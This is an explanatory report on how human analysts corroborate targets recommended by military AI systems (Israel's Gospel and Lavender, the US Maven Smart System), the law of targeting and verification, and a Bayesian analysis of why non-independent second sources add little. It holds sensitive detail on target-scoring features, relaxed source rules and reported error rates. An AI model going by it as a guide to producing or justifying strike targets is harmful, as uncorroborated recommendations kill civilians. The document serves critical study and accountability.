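# Human corroboration of AI-generated military target lists, and how it weakens under operational pressure

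## Target lists, the systems that produce them, and what corroboration means

Armed forces have long kept lists of the people, buildings and equipment they may attack. In the past decade, some have begun to extend those lists with software that searches intelligence data for signs of a fighter, a weapon or a headquarters and flags what it finds. A recommended target is a person or object that the software has flagged but no human has yet approved. Israeli and American officials say that people, never the software, decide what to attack. Part of the human work before that decision is corroboration, in which an analyst confirms the recommended target with intelligence that does not derive from the recommendation.

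Most of the evidence on how this works in practice comes from Israel's war in Gaza from October 2023 and the US campaign against Iran from February 2026. Both militaries keep their systems secret. Much of what outsiders know about the Israeli systems comes from anonymous serving and former officers, and the Israeli military disputes a good deal of it.

### From software flag to strike

The following invented example shows the steps in Israeli procedure for fixed targets, as the military and former officers describe it. Suppose a program compares several years of satellite photographs of a farm in Gaza and finds small changes in the soil beside a house, of the kind a buried rocket launcher might leave. The program sends the location to an intelligence analyst as a recommendation. Israeli software does make such comparisons, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation that the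 NZ Herald reprinted.

The analyst now has to check whether there is a launcher, using an independent source, meaning one whose errors don't come from the same data or assumptions as the first source's. An intercepted call in which a fighter mentions the launcher would qualify, but a second look at the same photographs wouldn't, because an irrigation pit that misled the program could also mislead the analyst. Checking that the intelligence behind a target is accurate is called vetting. Israel's military keeps a target bank, a store of targets that it researches and approves in advance. Three people familiar with the bank told the Post that analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep the information fresh. Officers say the military relaxed this rule after October 2023.

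Planners also need a civilian estimate, the number of civilians they expect to be in or near the target when the weapon lands. For the farmhouse, this requires knowing who lives there and whether those people will be at home. Five sources told +972 Magazine for its 2023 investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’* that for private homes this number appears in the target file under "collateral damage".

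Legal approval comes next. Five people told the Post that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it entered the bank. Validation is a check on whether a strike would be lawful and within the commander's rules, so a target can pass vetting and still fail validation. For example, a launcher may be real but impossible to hit without killing the family next door. After validation, an operational commander decides whether to attack.

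Months may pass between approval and strike, during which fighters may move a launcher or a displaced family may move into a targeted house. This is why there is a last check, shortly before launch, that the facts still hold. One source told +972 that in earlier Gaza operations, soldiers about to destroy a high-rise spent two to three hours phoning the residents, firing warning missiles and watching drone footage to see people leave.

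RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary from a British defence institute, describes a review after the strike that consists of two assessments, one of whether the strike destroyed the target and one of the harm to civilians. Both should go back to the analysts and the software, which will otherwise repeat their errors.

In practice, militaries follow this order less strictly. When a target appears at short notice, the same steps have to fit into the time available, and RUSI notes that this leaves less time to estimate civilian deaths. Israel apparently relied more on such strikes as it used up its target bank.

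### The Gospel

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) mainly recommends buildings and other structures as targets. It draws on a shared store of military intelligence that soldiers call "the pool". According to the Post, hundreds of predictive algorithms analyze intercepted communications, satellite and drone images, readings from underground seismic sensors, phone numbers and social media contacts. One image-recognition program learned to spot a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. The algorithms' estimates feed into the Gospel, which analysts can query. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, says in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) that other programs gather and classify the data before the Gospel makes a recommendation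 to a human analyst.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describes a smaller role for the Gospel. According to its account of its data tools (IDF 2024, updated October 2026), the program suggests objects that an analyst might research further, and no one may identify a target from that suggestion alone. In *Israel’s Targeting AI*, an early RUSI commentary on the war, Noah Sylvia also doubted that any army would trust a program to produce finished targets. He thought it more likely that the software found patterns and people built the target, though he wrote in 2024 that later reports about Lavender had challenged many assumptions.

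An analyst who receives only a place to look must still find evidence, while one who receives a ready-to-forward file with coordinates and a civilian estimate can approve it without finding any. The IDF has described its aim as a "complete match" between the program's recommendation and the analyst's, but a match confirms the target only if the analyst based the recommendation on other data.

### Lavender

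Lavender is a program that assesses people. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, first made it public, citing six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. According to the full text of his report, which Green Social Thought reposted, officers give the program data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program identifies characteristics, or "features", that those members share, searches for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gives almost every one of those residents a score from 1 to 100.

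Three people told the Post that a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changed address and phone number, or were mentioned in Hamas files. Some of these features also appear in a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book describes a "target machine" without naming Lavender, and Abraham took his own examples from it.

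Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the probable technique, "positive unlabeled learning", from a 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science. The program starts with some people whom the military has labelled as militants and a far larger number whose status is unknown. It has no verified set of civilians to learn from. The score therefore measures how much a person resembles those labelled as militants, and police officers or militants' relatives may resemble them too. Abraham's sources put the error rate at about 10 percent.

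A person's score puts them on the list only if it meets a threshold that someone has set. Unit 8200's data science chief said in a lecture that his staff rank the results and choose the cut-off. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days with few targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold from, say, 80 to 70 adds names to the list without any new information about those people. Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians.

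The IDF denies that any such kill list exists. It calls Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that a person's presence in it cannot by itself justify an attack. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, citing media reports, says Lavender also supplies suspects' phone numbers and home addresses. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", alerts officers when a marked person enters a given place, often the family home. A mistake about who holds a phone can therefore lead the military to bomb the wrong house.

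### The Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, covers more of the process than either Israeli program. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to apply machine learning to drone video. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, it now draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. Image-recognition programs draw yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another program proposes which aircraft and munition to use.

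From there a detection moves into an approval workflow. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report of May 2026, describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems. That was slow, but it may have given several people a chance to notice something wrong.

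Language models were a later addition. Multiple sources familiar with US operations told CNN that AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude had sifted data and flagged potential targets in the Iran war. Military Times reported in March 2026 that Claude, inside Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic before the war began, over the limits the company wanted on military use. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Maven had moved to other models "months ago" and its users now had Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT.

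A drafted justification can save a lawyer time, but it adds no evidence about the target. Machine-written intelligence reports pose a harder problem, because an analyst looking for a second source could count one of them, even when it rests on the same feeds as the original flag. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then overseeing Maven as head of the US agency for satellite intelligence, said that by June 2026 it would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, according to a fuller text of the Tom's Hardware article on SoylentNews.

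### What volume does to the check

The best-known figures on speed come from Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, a 2023 interview, he said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the May 2021 operation a new "machine" produced 100 a day. He was describing a directorate of hundreds of officers and soldiers who use AI, though people often quote the figure as the output of a program. He added that the military attacked half of the new targets. JNS reported a more modest claim he made while still chief of staff, that the directorate now produced in a month or two as many targets as the military had once identified in a year, so the 100-a-day figure is best read as a wartime peak.

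Even so, the change in the work is large. Fifty targets a year is about one a week, while 100 a day is about one every 14 minutes. Mimran estimated that with the older method, 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, or 60 to 120 officer-days per target. The Post puts the target centre's staff early in the Gaza war at 300. At 100 targets a day, a staff of that size would have three person-days per target, if its members did nothing else.

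Some of that saving is harmless. The older figure includes the labour of finding the target, which the software does quickly. It speeds up confirmation much less, because an informant still has to report back and a drone still has to watch a house long enough to see who lives there. As recommendations multiply, corroboration becomes the slow step, and commanders who want more targets have a reason to shorten it. Here, operational pressure means demands of pace, volume or urgency that cut the time and staff for each check.

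Strike totals have risen as well. Israel attacked between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in 51 days in 2014, and 15,000 in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, according to military figures reported by +972. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, about 340 a day. These totals cannot be used to work out how long anyone spent on each target, because planners may have prepared many of the targets years earlier. Preparing targets early reduces the pressure during the war, but the files can go out of date, as apparently happened with the school that a US missile hit in Minab, Iran.

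### Recommending, deciding and the law

None of these systems is an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and engages targets from sensor data without human input. Human Rights Watch, a severe critic of the Israeli tools, acknowledges that they give information to planners and that a human separately decides whether to attack. The IDF divides the work among an analyst who identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer who approves the identification, and an operational commander who decides on the strike. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has likewise told the Senate that "humans make decisions".

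These assurances specify who decides, but a commander can still decide on a target without knowing that nobody has corroborated it. One former senior official told the Post that reports to senior Israeli commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. Under the IDF's own description of the task, the analyst must examine the sources behind the Gospel's suggestion and consider additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could meet that requirement by carefully reviewing the original data, without consulting a second source.

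Three duties in the law of war govern the decision to attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the military ones. The duty of feasible precautions requires them to do what is practicable to avoid or reduce civilian harm, for instance by checking the target, choosing a smaller bomb or a different hour, or giving a warning. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

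Corroboration serves distinction most directly, but the other two duties also depend on it. If the disturbed soil on the farm is an irrigation pit, there is no military advantage to weigh against harm to the family in the house, so the strike cannot be proportionate, however accurate the estimate of civilian harm. None of the three duties specifies how many sources an analyst must find or how independent they must be. Armed forces set that standard in their own procedures.

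## The standard: what must be confirmed before a strike

The main legal text on checking targets is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it is not. Under Article 50, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52, if they doubt whether the enemy is using a house, school or place of worship for military action, they must presume that the enemy is not.

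The duty to verify a target is separate from the question of whether remaining doubt forbids the attack. An analyst who is nearly sure that a launcher is buried on a farm, but doesn't request a drone that could look at the spot that afternoon, has not done everything feasible to verify the target, even if the launcher is there. If the analyst tries every available check and is still unsure, the duty to verify has been met, but the remaining doubt may forbid the attack.

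The treaty doesn't specify how many sources are needed or how much doubt should prevent a strike. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes how the delegates who negotiated it rejected more precise wording. Australia wanted the presumption of civilian status to last until someone had established the person's status. Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted it to last until there were reasonable grounds to think the person was about to commit a hostile act. Schmitt and Schauss argue that the rule must tolerate some doubt, because armies have always attacked with less than complete certainty. They find firm agreement only that speculation is never enough to justify an attack.

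### What the evidence has to show

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a house that fighters have used to store weapons. Even if two excellent sources confirm that rifles were there in March, the house is a lawful target in June only if fighters still use it or intend to.

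Lawyers disagree about what an analyst must confirm before a strike on a member of an armed group. The US, like Schmitt and Schauss, holds that forces may attack any member of an organized armed group. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, would limit this to members whose continuous function is to fight. It regards the rest as civilians, whom forces may attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

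The disagreement matters for Lavender because its score estimates whether a person belongs to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. On the American view, an analyst who confirms that the person is a member of the armed group has confirmed the target. On the ICRC's view, the analyst must also find out what the person does in the group, so a second source showing only that he is on the payroll would not be enough.

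### Which states the rules bind

The treaty binds none of the three governments in the main cases. It had 175 parties by June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but the United States and Iran signed without ratifying it and Israel never signed. All three are still subject to customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Schmitt and Schauss write that the United States generally accepts the treaty's targeting provisions, including the duty to verify, as custom.

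The rules on doubt have a weaker legal basis. When the US Department of Defense first published its Law of War Manual in 2015, it denied that customary international law contained any presumption of civilian status. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage defenders to mix with civilians. Academics and members of Congress objected, and in July 2023 the department reversed its position. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, sets out the new wording, under which commanders must presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives.

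William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, points out in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the United States had long treated objects and people differently. It had accepted identical language about objects in a treaty on mines, but in a 1985 memo the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the presumption of civilian status for people because it would give guerrillas extra protection. By contrast, Schmitt and Schauss report that the experts who wrote a manual on cyber warfare accepted the presumption for people as customary law but could not agree about objects.

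The 2023 manual allows commanders to attack despite some doubt if they honestly believe that the target is a military objective, base that belief on the available information and take feasible precautions to verify it. It sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage expected. The manual explicitly rules out targeting someone solely because he is a man of military age.

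It also gives examples of feasible precautions. Staff can review how reliable their information is, check the location against no-strike lists, recheck previously approved targets at reasonable intervals, or gather more information, for instance by using a drone to identify the target visually. Finding a second source would count as gathering more information, so a commander may have to do it if circumstances allow, but does not have to do it for every target.

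Some military lawyers think even this revision went too far. Boothby agrees with two critics, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, that the treaty's presumption applies only once doubt arises, whereas soldiers following the manual would seem to start by regarding everything around them as civilian. Brian Cox, a former US military lawyer writing in the same Lieber Institute series, has a more practical objection. He argues that some doubt almost always exists, so a legal adviser who tells a commander to presume civilian status must also be able to state what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption, which the manual doesn't specify.

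### Israel's rules before October 2023

Israel's military had filled part of this gap with its own rules. Witnesses told the Washington Post that the rules for the target bank required two independent sources, continuous updating, and validation by a senior officer and a military lawyer. The bank's entries identified targets as specific as a particular tunnel or the floor of an apartment building, according to the Post's report in the NZ Herald.

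Given that precision, it matters whether analysts counted sources for the target as a whole or for each fact in the file. The witnesses' account leaves this open. Suppose an informant and an intercepted call both place a Hamas commander in a six-storey building, but only the informant puts him on the fourth floor. The file then has two sources for the building but only one for the floor to be bombed.

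Lavender had a separate rule. Two people told the Post that analysts originally needed two pieces of "human-derived intelligence" to confirm one of its predictions, and that officers reduced this requirement when the war began. Such a rule makes sense because Lavender works from surveillance data, and an informant who has met the man it flagged is unlikely to repeat an error that comes from his phone records.

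As reported, though, the wording is looser than the rule for the target bank. The two pieces of intelligence need not be independent, since both can come from one informant. "Human-derived" could mean either information from a human informant or information that a human analyst, not an algorithm, extracted from any kind of data. In the second case, an analyst could confirm a prediction by reading the same messages that had raised the person's score.

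### The IDF's public position

The IDF's own statements describe a duty to examine targets but don't specify how many sources are required. In its April 2024 response to Abraham's report on Lavender, the IDF said that information systems are "merely tools for analysts", who must independently examine each target to verify that it meets international law and the IDF's own restrictions (The Washington Times, 2024). The IDF also denied using any system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of data science described finding people who resemble known militants.

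In this statement, "independent" describes the examination, not the evidence. The IDF's account of the Gospel leaves the same gap, since additional sources are requested only where relevant. A strike file could therefore satisfy the army's published policy and still fall short of the practice the Post's witnesses remember.

Other accounts describe more checks later in the process. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the software's role "very preliminary". They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then study the recommendations in a "target room", and lawyers and commanders sometimes send them back. Elliott thinks the academics describe how the process should work, while Abraham's sources describe how people used the tools in practice. It seems fair to read the official statements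 the same way as the academics' account, as good evidence of what the rule was but weak evidence of whether anyone followed it.

### US vetting and validation

American doctrine relies heavily on required documents and named approvers. *JP 3-60* (2018), the current manual for all the armed services, divides targeting into six phases. During target development, staff research a target and build an electronic folder on it. This stage also includes vetting, when intelligence agencies can raise concerns, and validation. Planners then match weapons to the target and estimate the harm to civilians, and the commander decides whether to approve the list.

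The command that is fighting remains responsible for the research on its targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) allows a command to ask other organizations to produce intelligence on a target, but the command must still make sure that it meets its commander's requirements. By the same logic, a command could hardly pass responsibility for a bad target folder to an agency that supplied data to the software.

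Sources disagree about whether vetting is compulsory. When the standards became public in 2016, Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* described vetting as something a target folder "has to go through". It also quoted a rule that a folder without basic information on collateral damage is incomplete and should not go to vetting. Ten years later, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, called vetting an optional process that commanders may use before deciding on a strike. A former senior intelligence official told the Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Yet it remains unclear whether anyone vetted the school in Minab. Approval of a target does not prove that a vetting record exists, so an investigator should ask to see the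 record.

*JP 3-60* sets firmer requirements for other steps. Every target for which planners have worked out a weapon must also have an estimate of the expected collateral damage. The joint force commander then approves, rejects or changes the draft target list. If the expected harm exceeds the limits for that theatre, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president. By contrast, intelligence agencies "should" have the chance to raise their concerns again before the commander decides, especially if a long time has passed since validation. The firmest requirements are therefore the harm estimate and the commander's approval, and a target can meet both without anyone having corroborated it.

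A lawyer's signature is not always necessary either. Cox, who reviewed thousands of target files, wrote in a reply under Elliott's article that a military lawyer does not have to see every file, though he called full legal review a best practice where staffing permits. The Israeli target bank had a stricter requirement for legal review, according to the Post's witnesses.

In US records, "validated" can describe a database entry as well as a target. Under the Joint Chiefs' rules for the main military intelligence database, it can mean that an approved expert has accepted an entry as finished intelligence. A building could therefore have a validated entry without anyone having considered whether bombing it would be lawful.

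None of these American rules depends on whether a person or a program first proposed the target. The law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the targeting process they may use AI, as Lyngaas reported in May 2026. A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that after a mistaken strike, investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output.

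### Counting sources or judging certainty

The Israeli rules set a count, while most other standards describe how sure the attacker must be. Schmitt and Schauss collect several of these standards, which appear here with the Israeli rules and the US manual.

| Standard | Where it applied | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources | Israel's target bank before October 2023 | A minimum count, with continuous updating |
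| Two pieces of human-derived intelligence | Lavender's predictions, until the start of the war | A minimum count |
| "Reasonable certainty" | US ground forces in Afghanistan and Iraq | A degree of certainty that the target is legitimate |
| "Near certainty" | US counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, under a 2013 policy | A degree of certainty about the target and about the absence of civilian casualties |
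| No "substantial doubt" | The United Kingdom's reading of the treaty | A limit on doubt, subject to the safety of troops and the military situation |
| Honest belief in good faith | The US manual since 2023 | No fixed degree |

A standard that counts sources is valuable because outsiders can check it. An inspector can open a hundred files and see how many list two sources. Such a standard also makes any relaxation visible, because someone has to tell the analysts that one source is now enough, and they may remember the order. That is how the public learned that the Lavender rule had changed.

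But an analyst can reach the required number of sources without learning anything new, because an intercepted call and a colleague's summary of it look like two entries in a file. To apply the rule honestly, people have to know where each piece of information came from. One former senior Israeli official told the Post he was not even sure that the people preparing reports for commanders "knew the difference between the pieces of information". Counting sources also gives them equal weight, even though one live drone video of a crew loading a launcher is better evidence than two informants who have each heard a rumour.

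A standard of certainty can account for such differences. In a proposal that Schmitt and Schauss describe, the law professor Geoffrey Corn borrows a scale from American constitutional law, under which the police need stronger grounds for a greater intrusion. Attacking enemy soldiers or military equipment would require only reasonable suspicion, roughly what an American police officer needs to stop someone briefly. Attacking objects that normally have a civilian use would require probable cause, the standard for an arrest. If a civilian appeared to be taking part in the fighting, an attack would be allowed only if the person was more likely than not doing so. Attacks on unconventional targets away from active hostilities would require clear and convincing information.

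Adil Haque, another scholar they discuss, varies the standard with what is at stake on each side. A reasonable belief might justify attacking an insurgent leader if the attacker cannot wait for better information. Attacking someone who does only minor administrative work for an armed group might require near certainty, because mistakenly sparing that person would do the attacker so little harm. An army that applied this standard to Lavender's list would check the lowest-ranking people most carefully.

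All these standards depend on how sure the analyst is, which nobody else can observe. Two honest people may disagree about whether the same file amounts to reasonable certainty. A tired analyst may also come to accept weaker evidence over several weeks without anyone ordering or recording the change.

Lavender's numerical score does not solve this, because it measures resemblance, not the probability that a strike would be lawful. Even if it did measure that probability, an army would still have to decide how high the probability must be. If Abraham's sources are right that Lavender is wrong about 10 percent of the time, an uncorroborated recommendation would meet a standard of "more likely than not" but not one of "near certainty". An army that adopted the lower standard could stop corroborating recommendations and still claim to meet that standard. Doing so would not fulfill the duty to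 verify, which applies however confident the attacker feels.

### When time is short

How much verification that duty requires depends on the word "feasible". The US manual defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. Boothby notes that the United Kingdom used this wording when it ratified the treaty. Algeria's declaration, recorded in *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* on the Dutch government database Verdragenbank, likewise makes feasibility depend on the circumstances and the information available.

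The amount of checking can therefore fall without anyone breaking the law. If intelligence staff have a month to investigate the farm, they can question an informant and keep a drone over the house for several days. If a launcher there is already firing at a town, they may have only ten minutes and a radar track of the last rocket. A commander who attacks after ten minutes of checking may have done everything feasible if there was no more time, but not if a month was available.

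A military can loosen its internal rules in the same way. Schmitt and Schauss treat strict American-style identification rules as policy that goes beyond the law, and a government can withdraw a policy. Israel's two-source rule appears to be the same kind of policy, so cutting it was not in itself a violation of the law. The legal question for any given strike is whether a further check was still feasible.

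Feasibility should also be able to raise the standard. If software lets an analyst call up last week's drone footage of a house in one minute, it is hard to argue that viewing it was impracticable. Boothby similarly argues that if a military knows that cognitive bias leads to misidentified targets, and knows that measures such as training reduce it, taking those measures is part of its legal duty. The US manual treats them as extra precautions that the law doesn't require.

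Lawyers disagree about how urgency affects how much doubt may remain after a hurried check. The ICRC holds that attackers must reach whatever certainty they reasonably can in the circumstances, given the urgency and the harm that a mistake would do to their own forces or to civilians. The United Kingdom adds that the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or "preserve the military situation". The US manual includes the expected military advantage among the relevant factors and states that the law lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance". On the British and American readings, military need can therefore justify both a shorter check and more remaining doubt.

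Haque would require the evidence that a person is a lawful target to clearly outweigh the evidence that they are protected, and to be substantial enough to justify forming a belief at all. Urgency could not lower this minimum, so an attacker without time to gather that much evidence would not be allowed to attack. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Richard Durbin, have also objected that the manual says "feasible precautions" where the treaty says "all feasible precautions", warning that the omission could dangerously lower the standard.

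A harder disagreement is about urgency that the attacker has created. Elliott notes that Israel announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour. He argues that many of these strikes could have waited for a proper review, because Israel had no ground troops in Gaza to protect on October 8th and it is hard to believe that every target was an active rocket site. Cox replies that large-scale combat doesn't always leave time for a lawyer to see every file, and that the lack of such a review doesn't show that an army is careless about the law.

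Cox is right that a missing review proves little about any single strike. But his point concerns how many files the staff can handle, and a commander short of staff can also attack fewer targets. The legal texts do not settle whether a pace the attacker chose counts among the "circumstances ruling at the time". The US manual's reference to time and resources "reasonably available" at least gives an investigator grounds to ask why they were so limited. The question is most pressing for planned strikes on fixed buildings, where a day's delay usually harms the attacker far less than it would with a launcher about to fire.

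## What a second source adds, and when it adds nothing

Whether a further check is worth a day's delay depends partly on how many mistakes it would catch. Analysts can estimate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule also explains why some checks take up an analyst's time and catch almost nothing.

The rule is simplest when stated in odds. If 90 of every 100 people on a list belong to an armed group, the odds that any one of them does are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. When a second source confirms a name, the odds change as follows:

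*odds after confirmation = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the source confirms members divided by the rate at which it confirms non-members. A source that confirms 70 percent of members and 7 percent of non-members has a ratio of 10. A source that confirms both equally often has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

### An illustration with 37,000 names

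The following illustrative example uses two figures from Abraham's sources, a Lavender list of 37,000 people and an accuracy of 90 percent. The other figures are assumptions. At that accuracy, 33,300 people on the list are members of an armed group and 3,700 are there by mistake.

Suppose analysts check every name against an independent source that confirms 70 percent of members and 7 percent of non-members. It will confirm 23,310 members and 259 non-members. Errors then make up 1.1 percent of the 23,569 people confirmed, down from 10 percent of the original list. The formula gives the same result, since odds of 9 to 1 multiplied by 10 are 90 to 1.

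The check also leaves 9,990 real members unconfirmed, and an army that attacks only confirmed targets has to leave them alone for now. Commanders see this more easily than the benefit, because nobody reports back on the 3,441 people whom the check spared.

The list's 90 percent accuracy rate no longer applies to the people left unconfirmed, who consist of 9,990 members and 3,441 non-members. If a commander relied on that rate to attack them as well, about one in four of the extra targets would be the wrong person. One of Abraham's sources said of Lavender that "mistakes were treated statistically", meaning that officers accepted the average error rate for the whole list. The error rate among people whom a second source would have failed to confirm is much higher than that average.

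The next table varies the second check and keeps the same list.

| Second check | Members who pass | Non-members who pass | Likelihood ratio | Errors among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33,300 | 3,700 | – | 10% |
| One independent source | 23,310 | 259 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Two independent sources, both of which must confirm | 16,317 | 18 | 100 | 0.1% |
| A source that shares the first one's flaws | 23,310 | 2,220 | 1.17 | 8.7% |
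| A check that the person is male | 33,300 | 3,515 | 1.05 | 9.5% |

The flawed source confirms as many members as the independent one, so the army loses just as many of them as targets. But the flawed source also confirms 60 percent of the non-members, so the error rate barely falls. An analyst who sees only the confirmations can't tell the two sources apart, because both confirm most of the names.

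The last row assumes that all members are men and that 5 percent of the people listed by mistake are women. Under those assumptions, the check removes 185 women and misses every man listed by mistake. Abraham's sources said that for part of the war this was the only check on supposed junior militants, which the IDF denies.

In this calculation, two sources are independent if a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely. This must hold separately for non-members, whom a source can wrongly flag, and for members, whom it can miss. Two good sources can be independent and still agree often, because both are often right.

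An army therefore has to test a second source on people whom the software has already flagged. A program that looks for suspicious phone contacts might wrongly confirm only 7 percent of ordinary residents and look excellent in a test on the general population. The same program might wrongly confirm 60 percent of the people whom Lavender has flagged by mistake because of their phone contacts.

### Where the 90 percent figure came from

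According to Abraham's sources, the army first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified Hamas affiliation in 90 percent of cases. The army then approved its sweeping use. Meyer (2024) noted in the Fortune newsletter *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* that the magazine could not verify these anonymous accounts. RUSI likewise cautioned that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims without access to the IDF's systems.

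If the account is right, the method was a reasonable way to estimate the list's accuracy. If 90 percent of a random sample of 300 people were correctly listed, the true figure would normally be between about 87 and 93 percent. On a list of 37,000, that means about 2,400 to 5,000 people listed by mistake. The larger uncertainties are what the staff counted as correct and whether they sampled the same list that officers later used.

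To find out whether Lavender was right, the staff had to compare its selections with something. If they used the same phone records and contact lists that had produced the scores, the 90 percent figure would measure how often they agreed with the program, and would give little indication of how often both were wrong.

It is also unclear what counted as a correct answer. The sample reportedly tested affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. But B., the senior officer who used Lavender, took the figure to mean that the other 10 percent were outside the military wing. An employee of a Hamas-run ministry could count as correct under the first definition and as an error under the second. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry.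 If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have marked such people as correctly identified.

The list kept changing. B. said that it peaked at 37,000 names, and that the number depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When officers defined an operative more broadly, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. Lowering the score needed for a strike also lengthened the list. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 names that was 90 percent accurate, and officers then added 17,000 lower-scoring names, of which 70 percent were right. The full list would contain 7,100 errors, nearly twice the 3,700 expected at 90 percent accuracy.

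Even an accurate list of names can lead the army to kill the wrong person. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. Checking whether the named people belonged to Hamas would not reveal this, because the name may be correct and the person holding the phone may still be a civilian.

The IDF rejects the claim that its tools made targeting less accurate. It argued in a statement to the Washington Post, which the NZ Herald reprinted, that compiling information more effectively makes the process more accurate. Bayes' rule supports that argument when the pieces of information are independent, but adding a copy of a piece already in the file doesn't change the odds that a target is valid.

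### How confirmation becomes circular

According to Abraham's sources, the people Lavender mistook for militants included civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Which second source would catch a mistake depends on its cause. A man who shares a militant's name will also seem to appear on a captured membership list, but a photograph or date of birth might clear him. A civil defence worker who phones Hamas officials every day will look suspicious in any analysis of calls, but a neighbour could say what his job is.

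Programs like Lavender also leave analysts fewer independent sources to consult. Yossi Sariel's book on target machines recommended feeding them as much varied data as possible, including photographs, phone contacts and social media connections. This may well improve the first assessment, but an analyst cannot corroborate a person's score with a source that contributed to it. Being named in Hamas files reportedly raises the score, so an analyst who later finds the name in those files has learned nothing new. It is safer to use information collected after the recommendation, for instance by asking an informant about the man or watching where he goes.

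The same problem arises if Lavender is, as the IDF says, a database that cross-references existing intelligence. An entry then repeats what other sources supplied, so an analyst who treats one of those sources as corroborating the entry counts the same intelligence twice.

A soldier described a more elaborate case in the Post investigation that the NZ Herald carried. To find people Lavender had flagged, the IDF obtained live photographs of people in their homes, by a method he would not disclose. Facial recognition software then compared these photographs with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the people were still active members.

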